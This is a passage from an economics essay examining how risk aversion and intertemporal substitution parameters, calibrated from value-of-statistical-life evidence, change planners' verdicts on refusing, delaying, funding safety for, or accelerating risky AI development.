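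Suppose people learn that AI will raise growth from 2 to 10 percent, starting in ten years. For a planner with γ = 1.5 and ψ = 0.5, d is one-sixteenth of today's consumption. Before the news, the future is worth 2 times today's consumption, so the stake is 9.3. The price factor is 1/2, which makes the product 4.7. After the news, the future is worth 3.6 times today's consumption, so the stake rises to 13.2. The price factor falls to 1/3.6, which lowers the product to 3.7. The planner therefore pays 22 percent less for safety, even though more is at stake.

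The next table shows how the same news changes what several planners would pay to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk this year. The calculation leaves out later extinction risks, which would lower W.

| γ | ψ | Share of this year's consumption, before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.23% | 0.18% |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 0.33% | 0.36% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33% | 0.34% |
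| 1 | 1 | 0.35% | 0.51% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90% | 22% |

In the time-separable cases with γ above 1, the effect that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe has the right sign but is weak. The planner pays 8 percent more at γ = 1.5 and 3 percent more at γ = 2. The last row goes to the other extreme, since it's hard to believe that any society would give up more than a fifth of its consumption for a year to avoid so small a risk. That figure comes from valuing the future at 72 times today's consumption. Switching to risk-sensitive preferences would not change it, because the two forms coincide at ψ = 1.

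A planner with a lower willingness to pay chooses a more dangerous policy. With β = 2, a planner who was already spending enough on safety would respond to the news by letting the current hazard rise 18 percent if γ is 1.5 and ψ is 0.5, and 40 percent if γ is 1.

Even so, the case for faster growth holds in their model. Once the acceleration arrives, society passes through each level of technology five times as fast. For the planner with γ = 1.5 and ψ = 0.5, the hazard at each level would be about a third higher, so the total risk incurred there would still fall by more than 70 percent. Most of the harm comes during the ten years of waiting, when growth continues at the old pace and people take less care. The effect of greater wealth on willingness to pay, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress in their December 2025 revision, depends on γ and remains despite the reversal.

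The claim can also fail under transition risk, because faster progress then creates danger of its own and may make the future less valuable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that its effect on safety policy is then ambiguous, even in a time-separable model.

### Paying less to save a better life

A similar reversal appears in research on individuals. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm show that a person may pay less to avoid death when she gets more well-being simply from being alive, apart from what she gets from consumption. This can happen if she dislikes swings in well-being over time more than she dislikes risk, which in the Epstein–Zin case means that γ is below 1/ψ.

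They explain that the increase adds one year's worth of well-being to the present but many years' worth to the future, which widens the gap between them. A higher chance of survival would widen it further. If the person dislikes the gap enough, she is willing to pay less for that chance. She also buys more annuities, which pay out only if she lives. When the risk of death is small, her VSL falls exactly when S exceeds 1/(1/ψ − γ), which is also the condition for the prospect of growth to weaken safety policy.

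*A Comment on Two Recent Contributions on the Value of Life* identifies a similar property in the homothetic models with γ and ψ both below 1, and calls it questionable. In those models, consumption at a given age and survival to that age are substitutes, so a person who will be more comfortable at 80 values reaching 80 less. This follows from the two-factor expression. When d is zero, the stake is fixed at 1/(1−γ), so a better future changes only the price factor, which falls as W rises if ψ is below 1.

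Giving death a positive consumption equivalent, d, weakens this effect but does not remove it. If people consume $40,000 a year today, d is $2,500 a year for the planner with γ = 1.5 and ψ = 0.5. Better prospects raise this planner's willingness to pay for survival while the future is worth less than $10,000 a year, and lower it above that. With γ = 1, the turning point is only about $270 a year.

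No such turning point exists under risk-sensitive preferences. The utility lost through a sacrifice depends only on today's consumption, as in a time-separable model, so a better future makes survival worth more for any k. The reversal also requires γ to be below 1/ψ, which describes a planner who loves risk on the scale of lifetime satisfaction. Those who rule out such planners, as Armstrong and colleagues would, can keep Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim about anticipated growth, but anyone who combines a low ψ with a γ near 1 so that the model counts poor people's lives as worth living has to give it up.

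## Whether household evidence can set a planner's parameters

People trade off danger against money, for example when they choose a job. If those choices reveal γ, economists could measure a planner's risk aversion instead of assuming it. The most direct evidence is the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which willingness to pay for small cuts in risk rises when income rises by 1 percent.

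On a path of constant consumption, the VSL is proportional to v(c)·c. When consumption rises by 1 percent, v changes by γ − 1 + 1/v percent and c by 1 percent, so the elasticity is

γ + 1/v.

With v = 6, this comes to about 2.2 at γ = 2 and 1.2 under log utility. The formula also holds for Epstein–Zin preferences at any ψ, and for risk-sensitive preferences if γ stands for relative risk aversion at today's consumption.

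The economist Louis Kaplow argued in 2005 that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life should exceed relative risk aversion, γ. Extra income lowers the marginal utility of money, which alone would give an elasticity of γ. It also widens the utility gap between living and dying, which adds 1/v.

Kaplow's argument is hard to reconcile with the estimates. Estimates of relative risk aversion start at around 1 and many exceed 5, while most estimates of the elasticity are 1 or lower (Hammitt 2020, *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*). Evans and Smith (2010) offer one way to reconcile them by showing that the elasticity can fall below risk aversion if people can vary their hours of work, or if consumption and work are strong enough complements.

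### Estimates across people, countries and time

Some researchers ask survey respondents what they would pay for a small cut in risk and compare the answers of richer and poorer people. In Hammitt's review, the income elasticities estimated this way are usually below 1 and often below one-half.

Other studies compare the pay of similar workers in more and less dangerous jobs. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, use such studies to estimate the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life at 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimate it from surveys at about 0.55 in richer countries and 1 in poorer ones. One American wage study, by Kniesner and co-authors, finds a higher elasticity, which averages 1.4 and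 falls from 2.2 among the lowest earners to 1.2 among the highest.

Comparisons over time give much higher elasticities. Costa and Kahn estimated the VSL of American workers for each decade from 1940 to 1980, and its growth implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 2. Similar surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3.

Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, suggest a reason for the difference. They used the wages of more than 10,000 Taiwanese workers a year from 1982 to 1997, together with death rates in 26 industries. The value of a statistical life (VSL) rose about fivefold, from under $1 million in 1982 to between $5 million and $7 million from 1994 onwards. Household earnings rose by only 60 percent, and GDP per person by about two and a half times. A simple comparison of these growth rates gives an income elasticity of the VSL between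 two and five.

But a worker's VSL depends partly on which job she has chosen, and the available combinations of pay and danger changed as Taiwan developed. So Hammitt and his co-authors calculated a VSL for each worker from that year's pay and risks, then related it to household income and personal characteristics. The estimated income elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91.

The last column of the table shows the γ that each estimate would imply if v were 6 everywhere.

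| Evidence | Elasticity | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents with different incomes | 0.1–0.7 | 0.5 or less |
| US wage studies | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Wage studies outside the US | Just above 1 | Just above 0.8 |
| Taiwan, corrected for job choice | 0.65–0.91 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Taiwan, uncorrected | 2–5 | 1.8–4.8 |
| United States, 1940–1980 | 1.5–2 | 1.3–1.8 |
| Chengdu, 2005–2016 | 3 | 2.8 |

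The comparisons between people, taken literally, imply that γ is below 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner with γ in that range eventually lets humanity die out. The uncorrected comparisons over time imply that γ is above 1, in which case humanity has a chance of surviving forever.

A planner wants to know what happens when a whole society gets richer, so the evidence over time is more relevant in principle. But that evidence is scarce, and other things changed along with income. In Taiwan, for example, the workplace death rate fell by almost half and the average worker gained two years of schooling. The Taiwanese correction also suggests that job choice may have inflated the American figure, although job choice cannot explain the Chengdu result, which comes from surveys.

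Comparisons between people have a different weakness: the formula γ + 1/v describes a permanent difference in income, but some people in any survey are having an unusually good or bad year. If a good year raises only this year's consumption, the Epstein–Zin formulas imply that the payment for safety rises by 1/ψ percent for each 1 percent of extra consumption, so it reflects ψ instead of γ. If people save most of the windfall, consumption and the payment hardly change, and the measured elasticity is too low.

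### What separate parameters repair

In a time-separable model with v = 6, a ψ of 0.5 forces the elasticity up to 2.2. It also makes the VSL negative for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, whereas Viscusi and Masterman put the average VSL in lower-income countries at $107,000. (That figure is largely an extrapolation from richer countries, since few poor ones have good estimates of their own.)

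Epstein–Zin preferences remove the conflict with ψ. A person can have a ψ of 0.5 and a γ of 5/6, which together make death equivalent to zero consumption. The elasticity is then exactly 1, and every life has a positive value.

The model cannot produce an elasticity below 1. With v = 6, that would require a γ below 5/6, and the equation for d then has no solution, because even living on nothing would have to be strictly better than death. So the American estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 do not fit the model unless they understate the effect of permanent income.

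Separating γ from ψ does not answer Kaplow's objection either. The same γ still describes both gambles over consumption and gambles with death, so a person who is very averse to financial risk must have a high income elasticity of the value of a statistical life.

Risk-sensitive preferences fit this evidence less well. The value of life is finite and positive only if their elasticity exceeds 1/ψ. A ψ of 0.5 requires an elasticity above 2, and an elasticity of 1 requires a ψ above 1. Anyone who favors these preferences because they are monotone has to doubt either the low elasticities or the low values of ψ.

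### How much consumption is no better than death

A second check on a given γ is to calculate the standard of living that it implies is no better than death. With v = 6 and consumption of $40,000, the equation for d gives the following values.

| γ | d as a share of today's consumption | d per year | Income elasticity of the VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | $100 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 14% | $5,700 | 2.2 |
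| 3 | 28% | $11,100 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 64% | $25,600 | 10.2 |

A γ of 10 is common in finance, where it helps to explain the prices of risky assets. But it implies that an American who consumes half the national average would be better off dead, as would most of the world's population. That is hard to reconcile with the efforts that people on low incomes make to stay alive. With the same γ, someone who consumes twice the average would have a VSL about a thousand times the average person's, far more than any estimate of the elasticity implies.

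The figure for d is so high because utility falls steeply as consumption drops when γ is 10. After a 36 percent drop in consumption, one more dollar is worth 86 times as much as it is today. The total loss of utility by then equals the whole value of being alive, so death is no worse than that drop in consumption.

A different value of life would not solve the problem. A year of life would have to be worth about 4.5 million years of consumption to bring d down to one-seventh of today's consumption.

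The error more likely lies in assuming that a γ taken from asset prices also applies to large, permanent changes in living standards. Someone with γ = 10 would refuse a coin toss that would either double her consumption for life or permanently cut it by more than about 7 percent. Investors may demand high returns for reasons other than risk aversion, and even if they are this averse to ordinary market losses, they need not be equally averse to all larger losses.

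The other assumption that could give way is that one parameter covers both money and death. Córdoba, Ripoll and Yang (2020), in *The Full Recession*, use three parameters, one for substitution over time, one for aversion to consumption risk and one for aversion to mortality risk. Death has a value of zero, and a chance π of surviving reduces the value of life by the factor

π^(1/(1−m)),

where m is mortality-risk aversion, which must lie below 1. They choose m so that a 40-year-old's VSL is 150 times her annual consumption, or $6.75 million for someone who consumes $45,000. In their main calibration, this gives an m of 0.675.

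Aversion to consumption risk can now be 10 or 20 without making a low income worse than death. The VSL is always proportional to consumption, so its elasticity with respect to consumption is 1. But this proportionality is built into the model, which therefore rules out safety being a luxury. Aversion to consumption risk also no longer affects the decision about extinction. Because m is below 1 and death is worth zero, a planner with these preferences would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, even with a consumption-risk aversion of 20.

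### From small risks to large ones

VSL estimates come from small risks. Workers in Taiwan faced yearly death rates of a few in 10,000 or less, whereas the extinction risks in Jones's models reach several percent. Hammitt calculates how willingness to pay changes with the size of the risk for someone with $60,000 in wealth, a VSL of $10 million and a 1 percent chance of dying this year.

| Cut in this year's risk of death | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 3 | Elasticity of 10 |
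|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

The three columns show nearly the same figure for the smallest risk, the kind that researchers can observe, but differ by a factor of three for the largest. Hammitt considers the $48,600 implausible because a household like this already spends most of its money on housing, transport, food and other basics.

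People with a higher elasticity pay less to remove a large risk, because their willingness to pay for each further cut in risk falls faster as earlier payments make them poorer.

The same is true of an Epstein–Zin planner who would otherwise consume a constant amount forever. With v = 6, this planner would permanently give up 45 percent of consumption to remove a one-time 10 percent risk of extinction if γ is 1, 38 percent if γ is 2, and 19 percent if γ is 10. These shares do not depend on ψ.

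Greater risk aversion (a higher γ) makes a planner less willing to gamble on growth, because the planner values extra consumption less. It also makes the planner less willing to pay to remove a large existing risk, because the planner minds giving up consumption more.

### One death and everyone's death

Even perfect evidence about households' preferences would not settle whether a planner should adopt them. Jones's planner, for example, is indifferent between a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think the first is worse.

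If each person faces a 10 percent risk of death, that individual risk is the same whether everyone would die together or people would die separately. A planner who adds up how well off each person expects to be will therefore rank the two cases equally, however much people fear their own deaths. This means household data on mortality risk cannot be used to estimate how much worse extinction is than the same expected number of separate deaths.

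The planner can have its own risk aversion, separate from that of households. Suppose the planner applies risk-sensitive preferences to the population's total well-being, with v = 6 and constant consumption. This planner would accept the certain death of 14 percent of the population if k is 0.2, or 24 percent if k is 1, to avoid a 10 percent chance of extinction. Here k represents a view about catastrophe, and someone who thinks that only individual risks matter should set it to zero.

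People seem to care about more than the probability of death. Hammitt argues that the VSL is plausibly higher for risks that are dreaded, catastrophic or poorly understood, but he finds only weak evidence on how much higher. Such evidence would also show only what people pay to protect themselves from a frightening hazard, perhaps without considering the loss of future generations.

Growiec and Prettner warn that their model ties humanity's tolerance of extinction to individuals' willingness to shift consumption over time. They give an evolutionary argument for treating shared and individual risks differently. When individuals face separate dangers, the survivors can have children and replace those who died, but a danger that everyone faces together may leave no survivors. Natural selection should therefore favour more caution about shared risks than about individual ones.

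They answer that any extra weight on extinction would act like a higher discount rate, and they try several rates. Treating it this way may work for a hazard spread over many years, but not for an immediate gamble. In their results for γ = 1.5, a higher discount rate makes the planner accept a larger immediate risk of extinction, whereas stronger aversion to extinction should make it accept a smaller one.

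Growiec and Prettner also make an adjustment in the opposite direction. They suggest that a γ of 1 or less partly reflects the possibility that a few political leaders or company executives with an unusually high tolerance for existential risk will decide whether to deploy transformative AI. A γ based on these people's risk tolerance could help predict what will happen, but it is a poor guide to what a benevolent planner should choose.

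### Risk aversion over the length of life

*Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life* (Bommier and Villeneuve, 2008) questions a different part of the household model. A person with time-separable preferences, constant consumption and no discounting of the future is indifferent between living another 40 years for certain and an even chance of living 20 or 60. The philosopher John Broome called this sort of neutrality "surely implausible" in 1993.

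Bommier and Villeneuve define mortality risk aversion as a separate feature of preferences. In their simplest alternative, lifetime utility is

[1 − e^(−k·X)]/k,

where X is the sum of u(c) over the years a person lives. With constant consumption, mortality risk aversion is k·u(c), the rate at which each additional year of life loses value. If that rate is 5 percent, the even chance of 20 or 60 years is worth only 31 years for certain. As with risk-sensitive preferences, k also makes people more averse to gambles over permanent consumption, so this model separates mortality risk from consumption risk less fully than the one by Córdoba and colleagues.

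The evidence for this aversion comes from estimates of how the VSL of American workers varies with age, which show a rapid decline at older ages. Bommier and Villeneuve fit their model to these estimates and can match them, which the time-separable model cannot do. They conclude that current practice undervalues the lives of the young. But other studies find a much smaller decline with age, and Bommier and Villeneuve themselves describe the debate as far from closed.

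In their work on climate catastrophe, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber applied the same idea to humanity's future instead of a person's lifespan. A planner may reasonably want to avoid an early end to human history, but cannot take the strength of that preference directly from households. At the illustrative rate of 5 percent a year, the planner would be indifferent between 14 more years of humanity for certain and an even chance of immediate extinction or survival forever. At 1 percent, the certain period would be 69 years. A rate that makes sense for someone who expects to live for decades is far too high for a species that might last for millennia.

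### Recursive planners in a pandemic

Pandemics are a useful test case because a planner has to weigh a whole society's consumption against many deaths at once. Córdoba and colleagues ask what share of one year's consumption Americans would have given up to avoid COVID-19, assuming that, without restrictions, it would have killed 1.9 million of them within a year.

| Who decides | Share of one year's consumption |
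|---|---|
| Average 25-year-old | 5% |
| Average 60-year-old | 80% |
| Average across all ages | 41.2% |
| Median voter, aged 46 | 22.7% |
| Planner with mild aversion to inequality | 10.8% |
| Planner with stronger (logarithmic) aversion | 72.7% |

Lowering ψ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the average from 41.2 to 34.3 percent and the median voter's share from 22.7 to 20.5 percent. These changes are small compared with the gap between the two planners, whose figures differ almost sevenfold even though they use the same household preferences. The first planner gives more weight to young people, who have more life ahead of them but faced little danger from the virus. Greater aversion to inequality shifts weight towards the old, who faced much more danger. Córdoba and colleagues report results for several degrees of inequality aversion rather than deriving one from household behaviour.

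They also combine the economic and human losses into what they call a full recession. If consumption falls by 10 percent for a year and 500,000 people die, the loss to the average individual is equivalent to a 28.5 percent fall in consumption. The equivalent fall is 12.3 percent for the first planner, who values each life lost at $1 million, and 21.4 percent for the second, who values each at about $5 million.

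The two planners would agree if the danger were extinction and ψ were 1, because aversion to inequality drops out of the formula when people of every age face the same proportional cut in their chance of survival. Both would then give up about 78 percent of a year's consumption to remove a 1 percent risk. But neither planner has any special aversion to everyone dying together, and the model counts only people already alive.

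*Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life. Theory and Application to Epidemics* instead gives a benevolent planner risk-sensitive preferences and studies the same choice between consumption and deaths in a pandemic. But we may learn little about k from such choices. Suppose v = 6, ψ = 1, the discount rate is 2 percent, and everyone faces a 0.58 percent risk of death, the average fatality rate that Córdoba and colleagues use. The planner would give up about 82 percent of one year's consumption to remove the risk, whether k is 0 or 1. In Jones's gamble on 10 percent growth, raising k from 0 to 1 lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 36 to 5 percent.

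## How mixed calibrations change the verdict on slowing AI

Economists who study asset prices, climate policy and the value of life use different values of γ and ψ, which lead to different verdicts on slowing AI. The verdict also depends on whether "slowing" means refusing a dangerous technology outright, putting it off until the risk falls, or letting growth continue while spending more on safety. γ and ψ affect each option differently, so a planner can favour one and reject the others.

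### Refusing the gamble

Models in finance often combine high risk aversion with a high willingness to shift consumption over time. Bansal and Yaron's 2004 asset-pricing model, for example, sets γ at 10 and ψ at 1.5. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, bring that model's treatment of long-run growth risk into climate policy. Across the parameter values they consider plausible, the damage from one more ton of carbon in 2005 ranges from $35 to $115. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that a climate planner may want a high ψ for choices over long horizons and a separate, high γ to price unlikely disasters.

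Research on the value of life suggests the opposite. Following Cordoba and Ripoll's approach, setting γ = 5/6 and ψ = 0.5, with death equivalent to zero consumption, gives v = 6. The table shows the largest one-time extinction risk that each planner accepts under these two pairs of γ and ψ and two time-separable pairs, with v = 6 throughout. An entry of 100% means the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

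| Pair | γ | ψ | Singularity, using 1/ψ for γ | Singularity, separate parameters | 10% growth, using 1/ψ for γ | 10% growth, separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 2 | 0.5 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 1.5 | 2/3 | 17% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| Asset prices | 10 | 1.5 | 100% | 0.00003% | 100% | 0.00003% |
| Value of life | 5/6 | 0.5 | 7.1% | 100% | 4.9% | 17% |

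Someone who knows only that ψ is 1.5 might put 1/ψ, or two-thirds, into Jones's single-parameter formula. Utility then has no ceiling, and the planner accepts any gamble on a singularity short of certain extinction. With separate parameters, the cutoff is

δ* = 1/[1 + (γ−1)·v] × (c₀/W₀)^(γ−1),

where W₀ is the constant-consumption equivalent of ordinary growth. For the asset-pricing pair W₀ is 3.4 times today's consumption, so the cutoff is 1/55 × 1/57,000, or about one in three million.

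For the value-of-life pair, the mistake has the opposite effect. Using 1/ψ = 2 makes the planner look cautious, accepting at most a 7.1 percent risk of extinction for a singularity, when it would actually accept any risk short of certain extinction.

Using γ for both parameters also gives the wrong cutoffs. The asset-pricing planner's cutoff for a singularity becomes 0.18 percent, which is more than 5,000 times too high. The value-of-life planner's cutoff for 10 percent growth becomes 80 percent instead of 17 percent.

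The mistake is easy to make because in time-separable models, evidence about either parameter is evidence about both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, for instance, support their choice of a γ above 1 partly by citing Hall's 1988 study, which estimated how consumption growth responds to interest rates. That response is evidence about ψ. The distinction makes no difference in their model, but when the parameters are separate, Hall's estimate is little help in judging whether γ exceeds 1, and long-run survival depends on that.

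The one-in-three-million figure depends heavily on the calibration, though. It comes from matching v = 6 at constant consumption. If a planner with the same preferences expects 2 percent growth, the implied value of a statistical life (VSL) is about $1 trillion. If we instead choose d to give a VSL of $13 million on the growing path, the cutoff rises to 2.5 percent. But d is then about $90,000 a year, so the planner would consider living permanently at today's average American consumption worse than death. Neither calibration makes γ = 10 believable for choices about survival.

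The 17 percent risk that the value-of-life planner accepts for 10 percent growth is also sensitive to calibration. This planner's VSL on the growing path is only $6 million. Raising γ to 12/13 brings the VSL to $13 million and cuts the acceptable risk to 8 percent, but it does not limit the risk the planner would take for a singularity.

### Waiting until the risk falls

In the gamble above, a planner who rejects the technology must live without it forever. A more realistic model would let the planner delay it instead. Tom Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024) adds this option to Jones's first model, where the planner chooses how long to run a dangerous AI.

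Houlden also lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI and spreads the risk over the years when AI runs. With 10 percent growth under AI and a yearly risk of 1 percent, these changes alone lead a planner with nearly logarithmic utility to run the AI for 15 years instead of 37.

Houlden then considers an AI that raises growth to 30 percent, and a six-month pause that lowers its yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause increases welfare only if curvature is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts risk by the larger amount. The value of the future rises by 3.27 percent in the best case, but in other cases it falls by around 0.4 percent because the benefits of growth arrive later.

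When the planner can choose how long to pause, and each year of pausing cuts the yearly risk by a tenth, some planners wait 5 or even 13 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 0.27 percent. Houlden originally concluded that pausing was optimal only if risk fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. But in August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had found local rather than global optima, and that corrected code revealed more cases in which pausing was optimal. The original table's results showing no pause as optimal are therefore unreliable.

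Curvature discourages pausing in this model partly because the planner can switch the AI off again. Under Jones's original stopping rule, with 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, a planner with γ = 2 runs the AI for only five years, while a log planner runs it for 80. A pause that makes each year of AI use safer is therefore worth much less to the γ = 2 planner.

The result is different if adoption is permanent and carries a one-time risk, as in Jones's second model. In the following new calculation, each year of waiting cuts the risk by about 10 percent, and consumption grows by 2 percent a year before adoption and 10 percent a year after it. As before, v is 6 at constant consumption.

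| γ | ψ | Largest risk accepted if the choice is now or never | Wait if the risk starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 0.5 | 17% | 4.5 years |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 10% | 15 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.9% | 23 years |
| 2 | 1 | 5.2% | 47 years |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.00003% | Forever |

Even planners who would accept a 10 percent risk if they had no alternative prefer to wait until the risk is lower, so their willingness to accept that risk is not a reason to hurry.

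ψ affects the decision to delay much more than the decision to refuse. The two planners with γ = 2 accept almost the same maximum risk in a now-or-never gamble, but one waits twice as long as the other. Waiting means some years of slower growth in exchange for a safer future. A planner with a low ψ minds those years more, so it adopts the technology sooner and at a higher risk.

The asset-pricing planner never adopts the technology, because the largest risk it will accept shrinks by about 18 percent a year as society gets richer, while the actual risk shrinks by only 10 percent. If the technology could bring a singularity, the value-of-life planner would adopt it immediately at a 99 percent risk of extinction, even if waiting a year would reduce the risk to 90 percent. This planner places infinite value on any chance of infinite consumption today, but the value becomes finite if even one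 year of ordinary consumption comes first.

Of course, waiting helps only if something makes the technology safer in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan studies what happens when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In Gan's model, an AI lab divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Knowledge from safety research reduces the danger from all later models. A month's pause lowers total risk if

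m·A > w,

where m is the proportional reduction in later danger from a month of safety research, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from keeping the current model running for that month. Neither γ nor ψ appears in this condition.

Gan illustrates the model with judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates all software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A 12-month pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety, lowers that probability to 15 percent. A pause that starts in the final weeks does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and little risk remains for new knowledge to reduce.

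Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. In the scenario, no policy can do both if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed. Above 69 percent, a lab can meet both limits by spending a year on safety research and then developing AI at the original pace, with most of its computing still devoted to safety. At 69 percent, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 2 percent if the research is as productive as assumed.

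Gan does not put a value on catastrophe, so the model cannot be used to determine whether the remaining risk is worth taking. If we treat that risk as a single gamble, the cutoffs for 10 percent growth give a rough answer. At a 15 percent risk, only the value-of-life planner would go ahead. At 8 percent, the planner with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's parameters would too. At 2 percent, so would Jones's planner with γ = 2, but the asset-pricing planner would still refuse.

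### Paying for safety while growth continues

If AI development will go ahead anyway, a government still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives a simple rule for the share of GDP, s:

s/(1−s) = η·δ·Ṽ.

Here η is the percentage fall in extinction risk from 1 percent more spending, δ is the risk that remains, and Ṽ is the value of a person's remaining life in years of current consumption. With a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year, Ṽ is about 180. If δ is 1 percent and η is only 0.01, the rule implies spending about 1.8 percent of GDP.

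Jones's baseline assumes that spending reduces the risk more effectively. The risk is 1 percent over a decade, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Investing a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation gives no weight to future generations, and counting the equivalent of one extra generation raises the share of GDP to 29.5 percent.

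Jones repeats the calculation 10 million times with randomly drawn values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the dangerous period, since all of these are uncertain. The best amount of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the draws. It is zero in about a third of them, usually because the risk is small and hard to reduce, and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent.

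These figures depend much less on curvature than the cutoffs do, because Jones takes the value of life directly from policy practice. A planner deciding how much to spend on small cuts in risk needs to know only how much consumption people will give up for them today, which the VSL measures. Curvature matters more when the planner is gambling on a singularity, because it determines how today's consumption compares with levels that nobody has experienced.

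Curvature still matters a little, since spending on safety reduces consumption and each further cut hurts more. Jones sets it at 2. Recalculating the baseline with other values gives safety spending of 18 percent of GDP for a curvature of 1, 14 percent for 3 and 8 percent for 10. When preferences separate risk aversion from intertemporal substitution, the relevant curvature is 1/ψ, because the planner gives up consumption now to protect the future.

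The value-of-life planner therefore spends the same 15.8 percent as Jones's planner. The asset-pricing planner spends about 19 percent, or slightly less after allowing for the effect of γ on a risk as large as 1 percent. These two planners disagree about whether to gamble on a singularity, but they would choose similar safety budgets. Their budgets would diverge as incomes rose, because the growth of the VSL depends on γ.

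Using the VSL shifts the uncertainty to whether ordinary safety decisions reveal what societies will pay to avoid extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions whether they do and uses spending on asteroid defence as a test. Like an AI catastrophe, a large asteroid could kill people everywhere, and a country that prevents the collision protects everyone else too.

Chevalier roughly estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to reduce the probability of a devastating asteroid impact over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, this implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, compared with the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the years remaining after the dangerous decade. The estimate treats an asteroid large enough to destroy a city as though it would kill every American. Leaving out those smaller asteroids raises the implied value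 to about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's figure.

With either of these lower values, the best amount of spending in Jones's baseline is zero, but this doesn't show that spending nothing is right. In a 2023 survey, 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, so low spending may not reflect what people want. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, though some people may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths.

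Chevalier also points out that countries can free-ride on each other's spending. Governments outside the United States and Europe, for example, spend almost nothing on asteroid defence. The problem could be worse for AI, because if one country slows down for safety, others may see an opportunity to speed up. Jones's rule describes what a society should spend if it acts as a single decision-maker, and changing the two preference parameters cannot fix a failure to cooperate.

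### When speeding up is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour faster technological development because it shortens the time society spends at each dangerous level of technology. If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed, so moving faster does not make it more likely. They also argue that going back would not help. If the world returned to its condition in 1924, life might be safer for a while, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster.

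Faster growth can raise the chance of long-run survival only if such survival is possible, which in the model requires a γ above 1. Both time-separable pairs in the first table meet that condition, as does the asset-pricing pair. With γ = 10 and the simulation's other values, the hazard eventually falls by 1.6 percent a year, about four times as fast as at γ = 1.5.

So the planner who refuses even a one-in-a-million gamble on AI is also the one whose safety policy gives the strongest reason for faster growth. These positions are consistent because the planner can avoid the new risk altogether but wants to get through existing dangers quickly. Its high ψ weakens the argument for faster growth in one respect, because the planner would let the hazard rise during a short boom.

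The value-of-life pair fails the condition on γ, and under its planner's policy humanity survives only about another 600 years on average. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, freezing technology at today's level would keep the hazard at 0.1 percent a year, for an average of 1,000 years. The planner also spends less on safety when it expects faster growth, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten humanity's life expectancy when γ is below 1. For anyone who accepts these preferences, the model therefore supports stopping technological growth rather than accelerating it.

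Even when γ is above 1, the argument applies to technology as a whole and not necessarily to AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and speeding up only the dangerous technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. Proposals to slow AI usually aim to change the balance between the two by holding back more capable systems while safety research continues.

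*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the same reasoning about time and danger to AI alone. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power used to develop AI raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. But under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab later passes through the most dangerous stages more quickly. That benefit could disappear if rapid progress is especially dangerous.

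In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 revision, faster development increases both consumption and the chance of survival when growth is below the risk-minimizing rate. Above that rate, society has to decide how much risk to accept for extra consumption, and that decision again depends on γ and ψ.
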